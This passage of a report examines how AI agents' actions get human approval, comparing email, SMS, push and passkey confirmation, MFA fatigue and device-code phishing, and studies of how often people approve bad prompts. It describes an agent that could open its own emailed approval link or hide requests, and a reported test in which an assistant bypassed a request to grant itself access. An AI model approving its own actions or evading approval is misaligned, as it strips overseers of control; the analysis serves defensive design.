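| Could a compromised application forge a yes? | Yes | No, if the page verifies who she is | No, if the server verifies who she is |
| What proves a yes | The answer the application returns | The server's own record of what she did on the page | An access token |
| What happens if she ignores it | The application decides when to give up | The request stays unfinished | The request expires without a token |

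Support for URL mode is uneven. Vercel's *Form mode vs URL mode in MCP elicitation* reports that, as of August 2026, Visual Studio Code and OpenAI's Codex supported both modes, while Gemini CLI and Claude.ai supported neither. The agent Goose and Vercel's own toolkit supported only form mode, and in Goose an unanswered form timed out after five minutes. A server may use URL mode only if the application has declared support for it. If a bank used a chat prompt whenever URL mode was missing, an attacker who controlled the application could force the bank to use that prompt by declaring support for form mode only. The bank would do better to refuse a large payment when URL mode is unavailable.

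### Notification channels in current products

Auth0's overview of CIBA mentions push notifications, SMS and email, but lists only push and email as available channels. Push notifications go to Auth0's Guardian app or to a company's own app built with the Guardian toolkit, where the user can approve or reject the request without opening a browser, according to Auth0's *User Authentication with CIBA*. Auth0's *Email Notifications with CIBA* describes an email with a link that opens a browser session, where the user authenticates and then decides. Auth0 recommends push as more secure, and a company has to enable email explicitly.

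If the company has enabled both push and email, Auth0 chooses between them based on the requested expiry time. It sends requests that expire within 300 seconds by push and longer ones, up to 72 hours, by email. (An Auth0 API reference page still gives 300 seconds as the maximum.) Mara's 12-hour request would therefore arrive by email. This weakens the case for asynchronous approval, because people who are away for hours need it most, and Auth0 reaches them through the channel it considers less secure.

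WSO2's server can notify users by email or SMS, and it also has an "External" option. According to WSO2's *Configure CIBA Grant*, this option returns a link to the client application, which must deliver it to the user. A company could use this to send requests through its own messaging system, but a compromised client could withhold the link or present it with a misleading explanation, much as it could in URL mode. The Janssen Project's open-source server leaves notification to a script that the operator configures, for instance to send phone notifications through Google's Firebase service.

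### Three conditions for a useful approval

An approval protects Mara's company only if the right person gives it. In WSO2's demonstration, Alice clicks a link in an email and has to enter her password only if she is not already logged in, so someone else at her computer might be able to approve the trade. For the riskiest actions, IBM's design also requires the approver to touch a YubiKey.

The approver also has to judge the request. WSO2's email to Alice has the subject line "Authorize Sign-in Request". It opens with a notice that someone has started a sign-in to her account, and mentions the 38 shares only after that. At three in the morning, she could easily mistake it for a routine login.

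Finally, the agent has to perform the action the person approved. Alice agrees to one purchase, but the token she releases carries the general "stock:trade" scope, which the trading server also accepts for other trades. In Auth0's shopping example, the approval message contains the product and quantity, but the order the agent then sends to the shop can also include a price limit that the message does not show.

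## Does an email or push confirmation show that the right person decided?

With Auth0's software, Mara's 12-hour approval request would arrive by email, where her agent can read it. If the request is approved on Sunday evening, her company needs to know whether Mara approved it. Whether it can tell depends on what approval required. Clicking a link requires much less of the approver than using a passkey, a cryptographic credential that Mara keeps on her device and unlocks with a PIN, a fingerprint or her face.

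*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out detailed rules on such methods. The rules apply to people who log in to US government systems, and other organisations can choose to adopt them. They cover authentication, not the approval of payments, but they are useful for judging who gave an approval.

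### Email and text messages

An approval link that works without a login shows only that a person or program opened it. In NIST's guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues bar email from out-of-band authentication because a password alone may be enough to open the mailbox, and because someone may intercept the message in transit or at a mail server. An attacker may also reroute the message, for instance by falsifying the directory that tells mail servers where to deliver it. The ban does not cover codes that confirm an email address or help a user recover an account, because NIST does not count these as authentication.

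A code sent by SMS shows that someone could read the messages for a phone number. NIST classes SMS and voice calls as "restricted", a status it currently gives to no other method. An organisation may use them if it accepts the risk, warns its users, offers an unrestricted alternative and plans for the possibility that NIST will withdraw permission. Temoshok and colleagues also advise checking whether the SIM card was recently changed or the number transferred, because the messages may then reach someone else.

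These rules assume that the user types the code into the session she is logging in to. Mara has no such session open on Sunday, so a text message to her would probably contain a link. That link would have much the same weakness as an emailed one, although her agent is less likely to have access to her text messages.

### Push notifications, with and without a number

A tap on "approve" shows that someone had access to a registered phone. Because the phone can hold a cryptographic key, the tap is better evidence about the device than a click on an email link. It is still poor evidence that the person knew which request she was answering.

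Some push systems displayed a code on the phone and asked the user to compare it with one on the login screen before approving. Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept this, because people may approve without comparing the codes. A notification with only an approve button gives them even less to check. Asking for a PIN does not solve this either. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, counts "enter your PIN to approve" as a simple approval, because the user can still approve without knowing anything about the session behind the request. Auth0 may be right that push is more secure than email, but an approve-only push would also fail NIST's rules for logins.

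NIST accepts push confirmation if the user carries a secret from one device to the other. In the usual version, number matching, the login screen shows a number and the user types it into her phone. The secret must have at least six digits, work only once and expire within ten minutes. Microsoft's version had two digits when Weinert described it. Picking the number from a short list is not enough, because the user could guess.

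If someone enters the correct number on her phone, either she could see the session that made the request or somebody told her the number. An attacker can tell her the number and persuade her that the request is genuine. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* therefore states that out-of-band authentication is not phishing-resistant, even with number entry.

### Passkeys

Authentication is phishing-resistant if an impostor site cannot use the response it receives from the user. Passkeys achieve this through the WebAuthn standard, in which the user's device selects a key based on the website's verified domain name. If Mara opens a copy of the approval page on another domain, her device has no key for that domain and cannot produce a response that the real site would accept, even if she doesn't notice that the page is fake.

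NIST defines three levels of assurance. Services at the middle level must offer a phishing-resistant option. Those at the highest level must require one, and its key must be unable to leave the hardware. Passkeys that sync between devices through a cloud account do not qualify for the highest level, because the key can be copied. A separate hardware key, such as the YubiKey in IBM's design, can qualify.

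A passkey still does not identify a person with certainty. Mara could lend a colleague her phone and tell him the PIN. Temoshok and colleagues write that their protections are not meant to prevent deliberate sharing. The approval page should ask for a new passkey response each time, because accepting an earlier login would repeat the weakness in WSO2's demonstration.

NIST has a related requirement, authentication intent, which means the user must respond explicitly to each login request. A face scan may not be enough, because the camera could capture her face while she is using the phone for something else, so she may also have to press a button. This makes it harder for malicious software to use her credential without her knowledge, but it concerns only her intent to log in and does not show that she wanted to pay a particular supplier.

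A passkey also doesn't establish that the decision was Mara's to make. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes an employee's request to see a company dashboard. After the designated approver agrees, the software checks that the approver still has authority over the dashboard before it grants access. Mara's company would need a similar check if she had changed jobs or if large payments required the finance director's approval.

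| Confirmation | What a yes shows | What it leaves open | NIST's position for logins | Can an absent approver use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email link without a login | Someone or something opened the link | Whether a person was involved at all | Barred | Yes |
| SMS code | Someone could read messages for the number | Whether the number has changed hands, or she gave the code to someone | Restricted | Only if she can reach the session that needs the code |
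| Approve-only push | Someone tapped on a registered phone | Whether she knew which request it was | Not accepted | Yes |
| Push with number entry | The person with the phone knew the number | Whether she saw it herself or an attacker supplied it | Accepted, but not phishing-resistant | Only if she can see the requesting session |
| New passkey response on the approval page | Someone unlocked the key for the genuine site | Who knows the PIN, and who started the request | Accepted as phishing-resistant | Yes |

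### Requests that start on another device

Even with a passkey, Mara would be using her phone to answer a request that started somewhere else. Kasselman, Fett and Skokan examine this problem in *Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows*, which the IETF published as RFC 10027 in August 2026. (Kasselman is also the lead author of the IETF draft on agents.) In one of their examples, a viewer uses his phone to connect a new television to his streaming account. The two devices have no technical way to verify each other, so he has to judge whether the request on his phone came from the television in front of him.

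An attacker can start a request and persuade someone else to approve it. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, does not prevent this, because the victim supplies every proof herself. The attacker then receives tokens for her account without learning her password.

Kasselman, Fett and Skokan consider CIBA less vulnerable than the flow commonly used for televisions, because the user does not copy a code between devices. But someone who knows or guesses the user's identifier may still be able to trigger a request. They also warn that a request that starts without the user's involvement can reach her with no indication of who sent it or why. Requests from an agent working alone would normally start this way.

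Implementers must assess the risks before they use a cross-device flow, and should avoid one if they cannot reduce the risks enough. The RFC describes 17 mitigations and the limitations of each. These were not written with agents in mind, and some do not transfer well to agents.

They recommend checking, where possible, that the two devices are near each other, for instance over Bluetooth. This makes it hard for an attacker to send requests to thousands of distant people. Mara's agent probably runs in a data centre, so there is no second device near her to detect. She could still log in to the approval page with a passkey on her phone, but that would not show where the request came from.

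Another recommendation is to tell users to decline any request they neither started nor expected. Mara did not start Sunday's request and may not have expected one. She would decline most of her agent's requests if she followed this advice strictly. The approval page could quote her Friday instruction and name the agent, so that she could at least connect the request to a task she remembers. As with the payment details, the company's own software would have to supply this information.

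Restrictions on who can send a request are easier to apply to agents. The authorisation server could accept approval requests only from registered machines or a company network. In Mara's case, it could accept them only from the proxy that holds her company's bank token. A stranger who knew her email address could then not send her a request through the official channel. An attacker who manipulated the agent could still get a request to her, because the proxy is designed to forward the agent's requests.

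A bank can also require the customer to log in with a phishing-resistant method before it sends a request to her phone. Mara could do this on Friday, but the server would have to rely on that login for two days. Rate limits are simpler and would slow a flood of requests, though they would not stop one well-timed request. Banks can also educate users, but Kasselman, Fett and Skokan write that even well-trained users may be unable to tell a carefully designed attack from a normal request.

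### What formal analyses found

Researchers have also modelled these flows mathematically, along with their environment and security goals, and tried to prove that the goals hold. A proof can rule out every attack within the model, including ones nobody has thought of, but real software may have flaws that the model leaves out.

Kasselman, Fett and Skokan summarise four studies. In 2022, Bauer analysed a protocol for users who vouch for their own identity and confirmed that it was open to a known attack, in which a victim approves an attacker's request. Linking the two devices before the login prevented the attack in the model. The same year, Helmschmidt found the same attack in a draft of another authorisation protocol, GNAP. The attack failed if the model included a "careful user". This shows that users can prevent the attack in theory, but not that real users will.

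A 2020 study by Pernpruner and others is closer to agent approvals because it covered push notifications that ask a user to approve a login on another device. The researchers identified "implicit attacks", in which the attacker deceives the user into approving and so does not have to compromise every authentication factor. In 2023 they studied QR code logins and proposed several mitigations, including asking users to confirm that they had started the request.

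All four studies concern logins or similar exchanges that a person is supposed to have started. A model of Mara's case would also need to include an authorised agent that sends genuine requests for bad reasons. Linking the devices would not prevent an attack through that agent.

### How often people accept unwanted prompts

In prompt bombing, also called MFA fatigue, an attacker triggers repeated login prompts, hoping the user will approve one to stop the interruptions. The fact sheet *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that a user may receive hundreds of prompts in a short time.

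Verizon's 2025 data breach report found prompt bombing in 14% of social-engineering incidents, according to DomainTools. This is a share of known incidents and does not show how many prompts succeed. Microsoft's older count of 382,000 attacks in one year, reported in Dark Reading's *Microsoft Authenticator to Enforce Number Matching*, comes without a total to compare it with, so it does not give a success rate either.

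In September 2022 Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, wrote that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. He attributed this figure to the company's own studies but gave no sample size or method. It covers voice calls and text messages as well as push notifications. Comparable rates from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

If each prompt had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that a user would accept at least one of 20 would be

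1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

The 20 prompts are probably not independent, because they go to the same person. Suppose 1% of users approve everything and the rest approve nothing. Twenty prompts would then succeed against 1% of users, the same as one prompt. Any lasting difference in how readily users approve prompts brings the average below 18%. Fatigue could raise it, since someone woken for the twentieth time may be more likely to give in than she was at first. She may instead become suspicious after the third prompt and call the IT department. The 18% is an illustration of how a small risk can grow, not an estimate.

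The calculation is more convincing when the prompts go to different people. If 500 employees each received one unwanted prompt and each had a 1% chance of accepting it, five would be expected to approve, and the chance of at least one approval would be over 99%. In an ordinary login, an attacker needs each employee's password before the prompt appears. CIBA does not require a password to start a request, so it is important to restrict who can send requests.

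Weinert also claims that number matching and extra context, such as the login's location, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies with customers. He gives no figures, and Microsoft was promoting the feature, but the way number matching works makes a large effect plausible. WA SOC's *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), an advisory from Western Australia's government security centre, notes that users cannot accept a prompt without knowing the number, so sending more prompts gains the attacker little.

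The same advisory recommends investigating refused prompts, since a prompt normally appears only after someone has entered the correct password. A refusal from Mara would also be worth investigating, because her agent might have acted on a fraudulent invoice, and the next attempt might not need her approval.

### Approval of the wrong device

Device-code phishing is more recent evidence that people approve requests from attackers. It exploits OAuth's device authorisation grant, which lets people log in on televisions, printers and other devices without a convenient keyboard. The device displays a short code, and the user enters it on a login page on her phone or computer. The server cannot check whether she copied the code from her own television or received it from an attacker, so she may give the attacker's device access to her account.

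Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) reported attacks, apparently under way since August 2024, on governments, non-governmental organisations and a range of industries. The company found no vulnerability in its own code that enabled them. According to Information Age's *Australian Microsoft users warned of code phishing threat*, Australia's national cybersecurity agency said in 2026 that attackers were deceiving users into approving access, without stealing passwords or exploiting a technical flaw in Microsoft's systems.

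The attacks grew rapidly in 2026. Information Age reports that the security company Barracuda detected more than 7 million in four weeks up to late April. Push Security recorded a 37.5-fold increase in campaigns since the start of the year. Both companies sell protection against such attacks. Microsoft's codes usually expire after 15 minutes. This limit used to defeat many attempts, but it now stops fewer because attackers have automated the process.

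In September, Microsoft announced in *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) that it and its partners had disrupted EvilTokens, a service that sold the technique to other criminals. Microsoft attributes more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at 10,000 organisations to the service, according to Ticong's *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes* (2026). But attacks continued, and the security company Huntress traced 326 compromised accounts at 305 organisations to a single operation in November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026). The attackers registered 468 devices of their own to those accounts and kept their access even after a password reset.

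None of these figures gives the proportion of people who approved an attacker's request. Dividing Microsoft's 12,000 inboxes by Barracuda's 7 million attacks would be meaningless, because the companies counted different things over different periods. Microsoft's and Huntress's figures both average little more than one account per organisation, so one mistaken approval is often enough to affect an organisation.

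A passkey protects its owner from a fake website, but here the login page is real, so a victim who used a passkey would still give the attacker's device access. CIBA does not have the same weakness, but Mara would similarly have to judge whether a request on a genuine approval page came from her own agent or from someone else.

### An agent that can open its own approval link

Temoshok and colleagues advise against email because outsiders could get into a mailbox or intercept its messages. But Mara has given her own agent access to her mailbox. If Auth0's software emails her a link that is enough by itself to approve the payment, the agent can approve its own request. This is an inference from how the parts fit together, not a reported attack.

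An agent could approve its own request without being malicious. Vuppala describes a test in which an assistant could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access directly, although nobody had told it to. An agent with an overdue invoice and an approval link in the same inbox might similarly click the link itself. According to Biometric Update's article, the record of an approval "means nothing" if the agent can click the button itself.

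Requiring a login stops an agent from approving a payment just by opening the emailed link, but the agent may have other ways to approve it. An agent that operates Mara's browser could open the link in a session where she is already logged in. If the approval service sends account-recovery codes by email, the agent could read one and might be able to set a new password. NIST's exemption for recovery codes is reasonable when only the owner reads the mailbox, but it becomes riskier when software reads it too. An agent with permission to change the mailbox could also delete the request or add a message that makes it look routine. If the company treats silence as a refusal, deleting the request would only delay the payment.

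The company could send approval requests to an address the agent cannot read, or have the proxy in front of the mailbox hide them. Both measures depend on someone remembering them whenever an agent gets new access. Requiring something the agent cannot produce is safer, and Vuppala suggests a passkey tap or biometric check for higher-risk approvals.

Other approval channels can have the same problem as email. Many people read text messages on their computers, where a desktop agent may be able to see them, and some approval prompts appear in a browser. In each case, the company should check whether the agent can reach everything needed to approve a request itself.

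### A number on a screen nobody is watching

Number entry works because a person who is logging in can see the login screen. Dark Reading describes it as a way to stop users from accepting a login when they are not in front of that screen. But Mara has no such screen on Sunday, and CIBA's binding message had the same problem. Strict number entry would make her wait until she could open the agent's session, which would remove much of the benefit of asking her on her phone.

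Including the number in the notification would be easier for her, but she could then copy it without knowing anything about the session behind the request. Sending it in a separate email would show only that she could read her mailbox, and the agent can read it too.

Mara might be able to open the agent's conversation on her phone to find the number. This would confirm that the request came from her agent's session, which would help against a stranger's request. It would not help with the fraudulent invoice, because her agent did make that request and the number would match even if the agent was acting on false information. No source cited here tests number matching with agents, so this too is an inference from how the method works.

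### Email as a pointer to a stronger check

NIST's ban covers email as a means of authentication, so it does not rule out an email that only tells Mara a request is waiting. Auth0's approval emails, for example, lead to a page that requires a login. If that page requires a new passkey response, an attacker cannot approve the payment just by getting into her mailbox or intercepting the message.

NIST gives an out-of-band login ten minutes, while Mara's request stays open for 12 hours. This arrangement also lets both limits stand, as long as she authenticates when she answers the request. A login from days earlier should not count as her response.

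The reply is convincing if the page uses a passkey. It is weaker if the page accepts a password, because an attacker can imitate the email and collect the password on a fake page. It fails if clicking the link is enough to record the approval. A product described as having "email approval" could work in any of these three ways.

Even with a passkey, the email may reveal the supplier and the amount to anyone who can read the mailbox. Employees who regularly receive approval links also learn to click on links in urgent messages about money, which is what fraudsters want them to do. The company could leave out the link and ask Mara to open the approvals page from a bookmark or an app. A push notification could also prompt her to do this. If both methods require the same page and passkey, the choice between them mainly affects how quickly she sees the request and who else can read it.

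### Data that would settle the dispute

Companies that run approval systems already have some of the necessary data. They could publish how many requests they sent through each channel, how many people approved, refused or ignored them, and how many approvals the supposed approver later disowned. They should report rates both per request and per person, because a few careless users could account for most mistakes. They would also need to report repeated prompts separately, to show whether people approve more often as they tire or less often as they become suspicious.

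A controlled trial would provide better evidence. Consenting employees would receive real requests from their agents, mixed with a few harmless ones that their agents had not made. Researchers would randomly assign the employees to an emailed link that approves the request when opened, an approve-only push, or an email or push that leads to the same passkey page. They would then count wrongful approvals and missed genuine requests. If email and push produced the same number of errors when both led to the passkey page, the case against email would apply mainly to links that approve requests when opened.

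Such a trial would need about 4,700 people per channel, each receiving one false request, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful approvals from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level. The size required may be one reason why useful rates are scarce.

The mailbox problem would be easier to test. A company could give an agent access to a test mailbox, an urgent task and a pending approval, and see whether the approval ever went through without a person. Vuppala recommends a similar check before release. The agent faces the same pressure as in his first test, and the application has to refuse the agent's attempt to grant access.

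## Do people check what they approve?

Suppose Mara answers Sunday's request with her passkey, on the genuine approval page. Her company knows that she approved the payment, but not whether she looked at the account number. Her approval protects the company only if she would have refused a bad request. In experiments, people asked to confirm payments or an agent's actions have approved many bad ones, though the share varies widely with the task. Some developers conclude that software should ask people less often and save their attention for the riskiest requests. Others want a model to make most decisions.

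### Bank customers and altered account numbers

By 2008, some banks were asking customers to confirm each payment over a second channel. In one common method, the bank texted the customer the payment details and a one-time code. It expected her to check the details against the payment she intended before typing the code into its website. If malicious software on her computer had changed the payee, the text would show the wrong payee.

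AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, tested such methods with participants playing customers of a simulated bank, and secretly changed the account number in some payments. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports that 21% of participants failed to notice when half the digits were different, and that 61% of the altered payments went through when only one digit in eight was different. Alzomai and his colleagues call the attacks with the larger change realistic, which makes sense because a thief will rarely control an account whose number is one digit away from the intended one. They also warn that international account numbers, which can run to 30 digits, are harder to compare, and that people who must check every payment may stop doing so.

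Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices by transfer, using the confirmation method they used at their own bank. During the second payment, the researchers replaced the payee's account number and showed the false number on the confirmation page. A majority of participants did not verify their payments at all. Many relied on the false details on the screen instead of the invoice, so everything appeared to match. People with a technical background or experience of several confirmation methods were less likely to be deceived.

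These participants had entered the payments themselves a moment earlier. Mara did not enter Sunday's payment, so she has no fresh memory of the right number. She would have to compare the request with the accounting system, not the invoice, because the fraudulent invoice contains the same number as the request.

Alzomai and colleagues proposed having software make the comparison. The customer would photograph her computer screen, and her phone would read the number from the photo and check it against the text message. Twelve people tried the photographing step 60 times in total, and the phone read the details correctly 49 times. At Mara's company, the proxy that holds the bank token already has both account numbers, so it can compare them without a photo.

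### Experiments with agents' permission prompts

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a final sample of 113 US residents who did not work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

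Thirty-four of the participants had to approve or refuse every action. They refused 60% of the overreaching actions and approved 94% of the necessary ones, so they were not approving everything blindly. Some of the overreaching actions may have been reasonable to approve. For example, most participants allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a traveller might welcome. But they also approved about a third of the requests for the other six overreaching actions.

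Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger test with rarer bad requests. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can run commands on a programmer's computer, and by default it used to ask first. For the study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

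The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because software asks for their approval so often. However, Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to see it late, the decline would partly reflect differences between testers. The testers also worked in an unfamiliar environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an owner would be, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval, so an independent replication would be valuable.

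The gap between 60% and 13.6% is hard to interpret because the two experiments differ in many ways. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of familiar actions, and more than a third of the prompts concerned overreach. Anthropic's testers read computer commands, and each saw one bad command among many good ones. Real approvers probably resemble the testers in how rarely they see a bad request, but if the request is about a payment, what they read is probably closer to what Yan's participants saw.

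Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that how closely one person watches an agent also varies during the day, depending on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how tired or short of time they are.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many users were approving by reflex.

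Users may have been approving requests without checking them, but the approval rate alone cannot establish this, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose one request in a hundred is bad. Someone who checks perfectly will approve 99% of requests, and someone who never looks will approve all of them. The observed rate of 97% is lower than both, so users must also have refused some harmless requests, perhaps because they had changed their minds or wanted the work done differently. To tell careful users from careless ones, a company has to know which requests were bad and how many of those the users refused.

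Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of those plans. The same users are evidently willing to reject a request when they care about it. But they can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate does not show that people detect danger better in a plan than in a command.

The 97% covers only the requests that users still chose to see, and many users have turned off some or all of their prompts. In June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and that another 43% have rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which has much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

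### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

Manual approval was the default at the time, so part of this rise may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because users who were disappointed with the agent have presumably stopped using it. The figures therefore do not show how much any one person's trust grew.

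Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Not all of these interruptions were about safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction, and 17% came from users who found the agent slow or stuck.

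Interrupting an agent may work well enough for programming, where a user can usually review and reverse an edit. It would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted with a single request, and Mara could not interrupt a bank transfer after it was sent.

The same study covered nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% of the calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, where approving every step is least practical. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgements from single calls, without the rest of the session. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that pays invoices would have a higher share of irreversible actions.

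### A calculation with 400 requests

Invented numbers can illustrate the case for asking less often. Suppose an agent makes 400 requests and 4 are wrong. If the software asks a person to approve all 400 and she catches 2 of the wrong ones, the other 2 go through.

Now suppose the software asks only about the 40 riskiest requests, and these contain 3 of the 4 wrong ones. With fewer decisions to make, she catches 90% of those she sees. On average 0.3 of the three go through, together with the one that nobody asked her about:

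```
ask about all 400:        4 x (1 - 0.5)      = 2.0 go through
ask about the 40:         1 + 3 x (1 - 0.9)  = 1.3 go through
```

The advantage depends on how much more carefully she checks the short list. If c is the share she catches there, asking about 40 is better only when

1 + 3 × (1 − c) < 2, which means c > 2/3.

More generally, suppose she catches a share *a* of the wrong requests when the software asks about everything, and the short list contains a share *r* of them. She does better with the short list only if she catches more than *a*/*r* of the wrong requests on it. The more wrong requests the list leaves out, the larger the share she has to catch of those that remain. If the list contained only 2 of the 4 wrong requests, she would have to catch both to match the first design.

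Evidence is mixed on whether people check a short list more carefully. If a shorter list kept Anthropic's testers at their early rate of 17% instead of the later 5%, the short list in this example would let through 3.5 wrong requests rather than 3.8, which is still not safe. In Yan's study, a second group of 44 people supervised the same day with a model that ran eight actions automatically and referred ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants refused 54% of the overreach, compared with 60% among people who decided on all 18 actions, so the shorter list gave no visible improvement. The difference may be due to chance, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

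The calculation also counts every wrong request equally. If the one outside the list is a 50,000 euro transfer, the second design could lose more money even with fewer mistakes. Much depends on how the software defines risk. A list chosen by amount might leave out Mara's invoice, which is below her 5,000 euro limit, but a list of all requests with new account numbers would include it.

### Fewer requests and grouped requests

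An agent can reduce the number of approval requests by choosing a different plan. Zhou and Zhang describe Prudentia, a system that gives the agent the relevant policies and the restrictions on each piece of data while it plans, so it can avoid steps that would lead to unnecessary requests. This works only if a plan with fewer sensitive steps exists.

Services can also make more actions reversible. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or a way to undo the action afterwards. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has the same effect.

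Requests could also be grouped. Mara could receive one page for the whole weekend, with a single line for the payments to known accounts and a separate question about the new account. A page that listed twelve payments above a single "approve all" button would also mean fewer prompts, but the new account number would probably be easier to miss than in a request of its own. None of the experiments above tested grouped requests.

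### Rules that users write in advance

Yan had a third group of 35 people set rules before the scripted day began. Each person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The software then need not ask a user who has already decided, for example, that an assistant may never read her private messages. Yan calls these rules about consequences because one rule covers every tool that has the same effect.

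| | Person decides on every action | Model refers some actions | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach actions shown to each person, out of 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Share of those that the person refused | 60% | 54% | 33% |
| Share of all overreach stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

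The rules gave the weakest protection of the three. After statistical adjustment, they stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action. The difference from the group with the model was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The main reason for the weak protection was that participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Participants had just approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

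It is unclear why this group approved so much more, and Yan does not claim to know. People who strongly objected to an action may have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the count, leaving more willing people in it. That cannot explain the whole difference, because 19 of the 31 people who saw a prompt for the $12 travel insurance approved it. Even if all four people who saw no prompt would have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 35% among those who decided on every action, though the groups are small.

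Some of these approvals contradicted participants' earlier answers, which makes it harder to treat them as considered choices. Before the task, all participants said how the assistant should handle certain examples. Participants in the rules group were later asked to approve 56 overreach actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. They still reported feeling as much in control as everyone else.

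"Ask" may also have been a reasonable response to very broad categories. A person who chose "never" for spending money would have blocked the airport ride she needed. For private data, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked nothing they needed, because every private-data action in the test was overreach. But they could not have known that when they wrote the rule.

The software that assigns each tool to a category also makes mistakes. Yan used fixed, hand-checked categories in the experiment but separately tested how well a language model could assign them. With a simulated "never" rule, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it should not have. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary stops to 7%. When the model repeatedly classified ten deliberately difficult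 tools, it gave inconsistent answers about what five of them do.

Janus, another system for reusable decisions, lets the user add rules as cases arise. According to Zhou and Zhang, it first applies her standing rules and passes any call they do not approve to a permission assistant, which can consult her and turn her answer into a broader rule. Yan reports that tests with simulated users showed that a rule that suits one case may not suit a later one. If Mara approves the supplier's new account, for instance, the assistant might propose allowing all payments to that supplier, which would let through the next invoice with a changed account number. Tests with simulated users cannot show how often a busy person would accept such a proposal. Conleash, which Yan also mentions, reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments. That would be safer for Mara, but she would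 receive more requests.

### Predicting what the user would say

A system could also learn from a user's past choices and answer for her. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) applies this idea to personal data. In its user study, participants imagined training a futuristic personal assistant and saw short scenarios in which the assistant needed their data for a request generated by a language model. The study aimed to identify what influences people's permission decisions, such as their concern about privacy or the context of the request, so that software could take it into account. The user still has to decide when her known preferences do not cover a new case.

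The overall accuracy of such a predictor can be misleading. If 4 requests in 400 are wrong, a program that approves every request is right 99% of the time. The useful figures are the share of wrong requests the predictor approves and the share of decisions it leaves to the person.

Training data is also hard to choose. People's answers to imaginary scenarios may not match what they do later, as the 24 approvals in Yan's study suggest. Real approvals may include careless ones, and a system that learned from them would repeat the carelessness. Even a correct prediction could do harm. If Mara would approve Sunday's payment because she recognised the supplier's name, software that predicted her answer would send the money to the thief.

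### A model that approves routine actions

Auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to permission prompts, uses a language model to judge whether each action is acceptable. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and small-team plans in August 2026.

The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check by the model. For most other actions, such as shell commands, a quick first check either allows the action or flags it for a slower check that reasons about it in more detail. Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. This prevents planted instructions in that content, or a persuasive excuse from the agent, from reaching the model that makes the decision.

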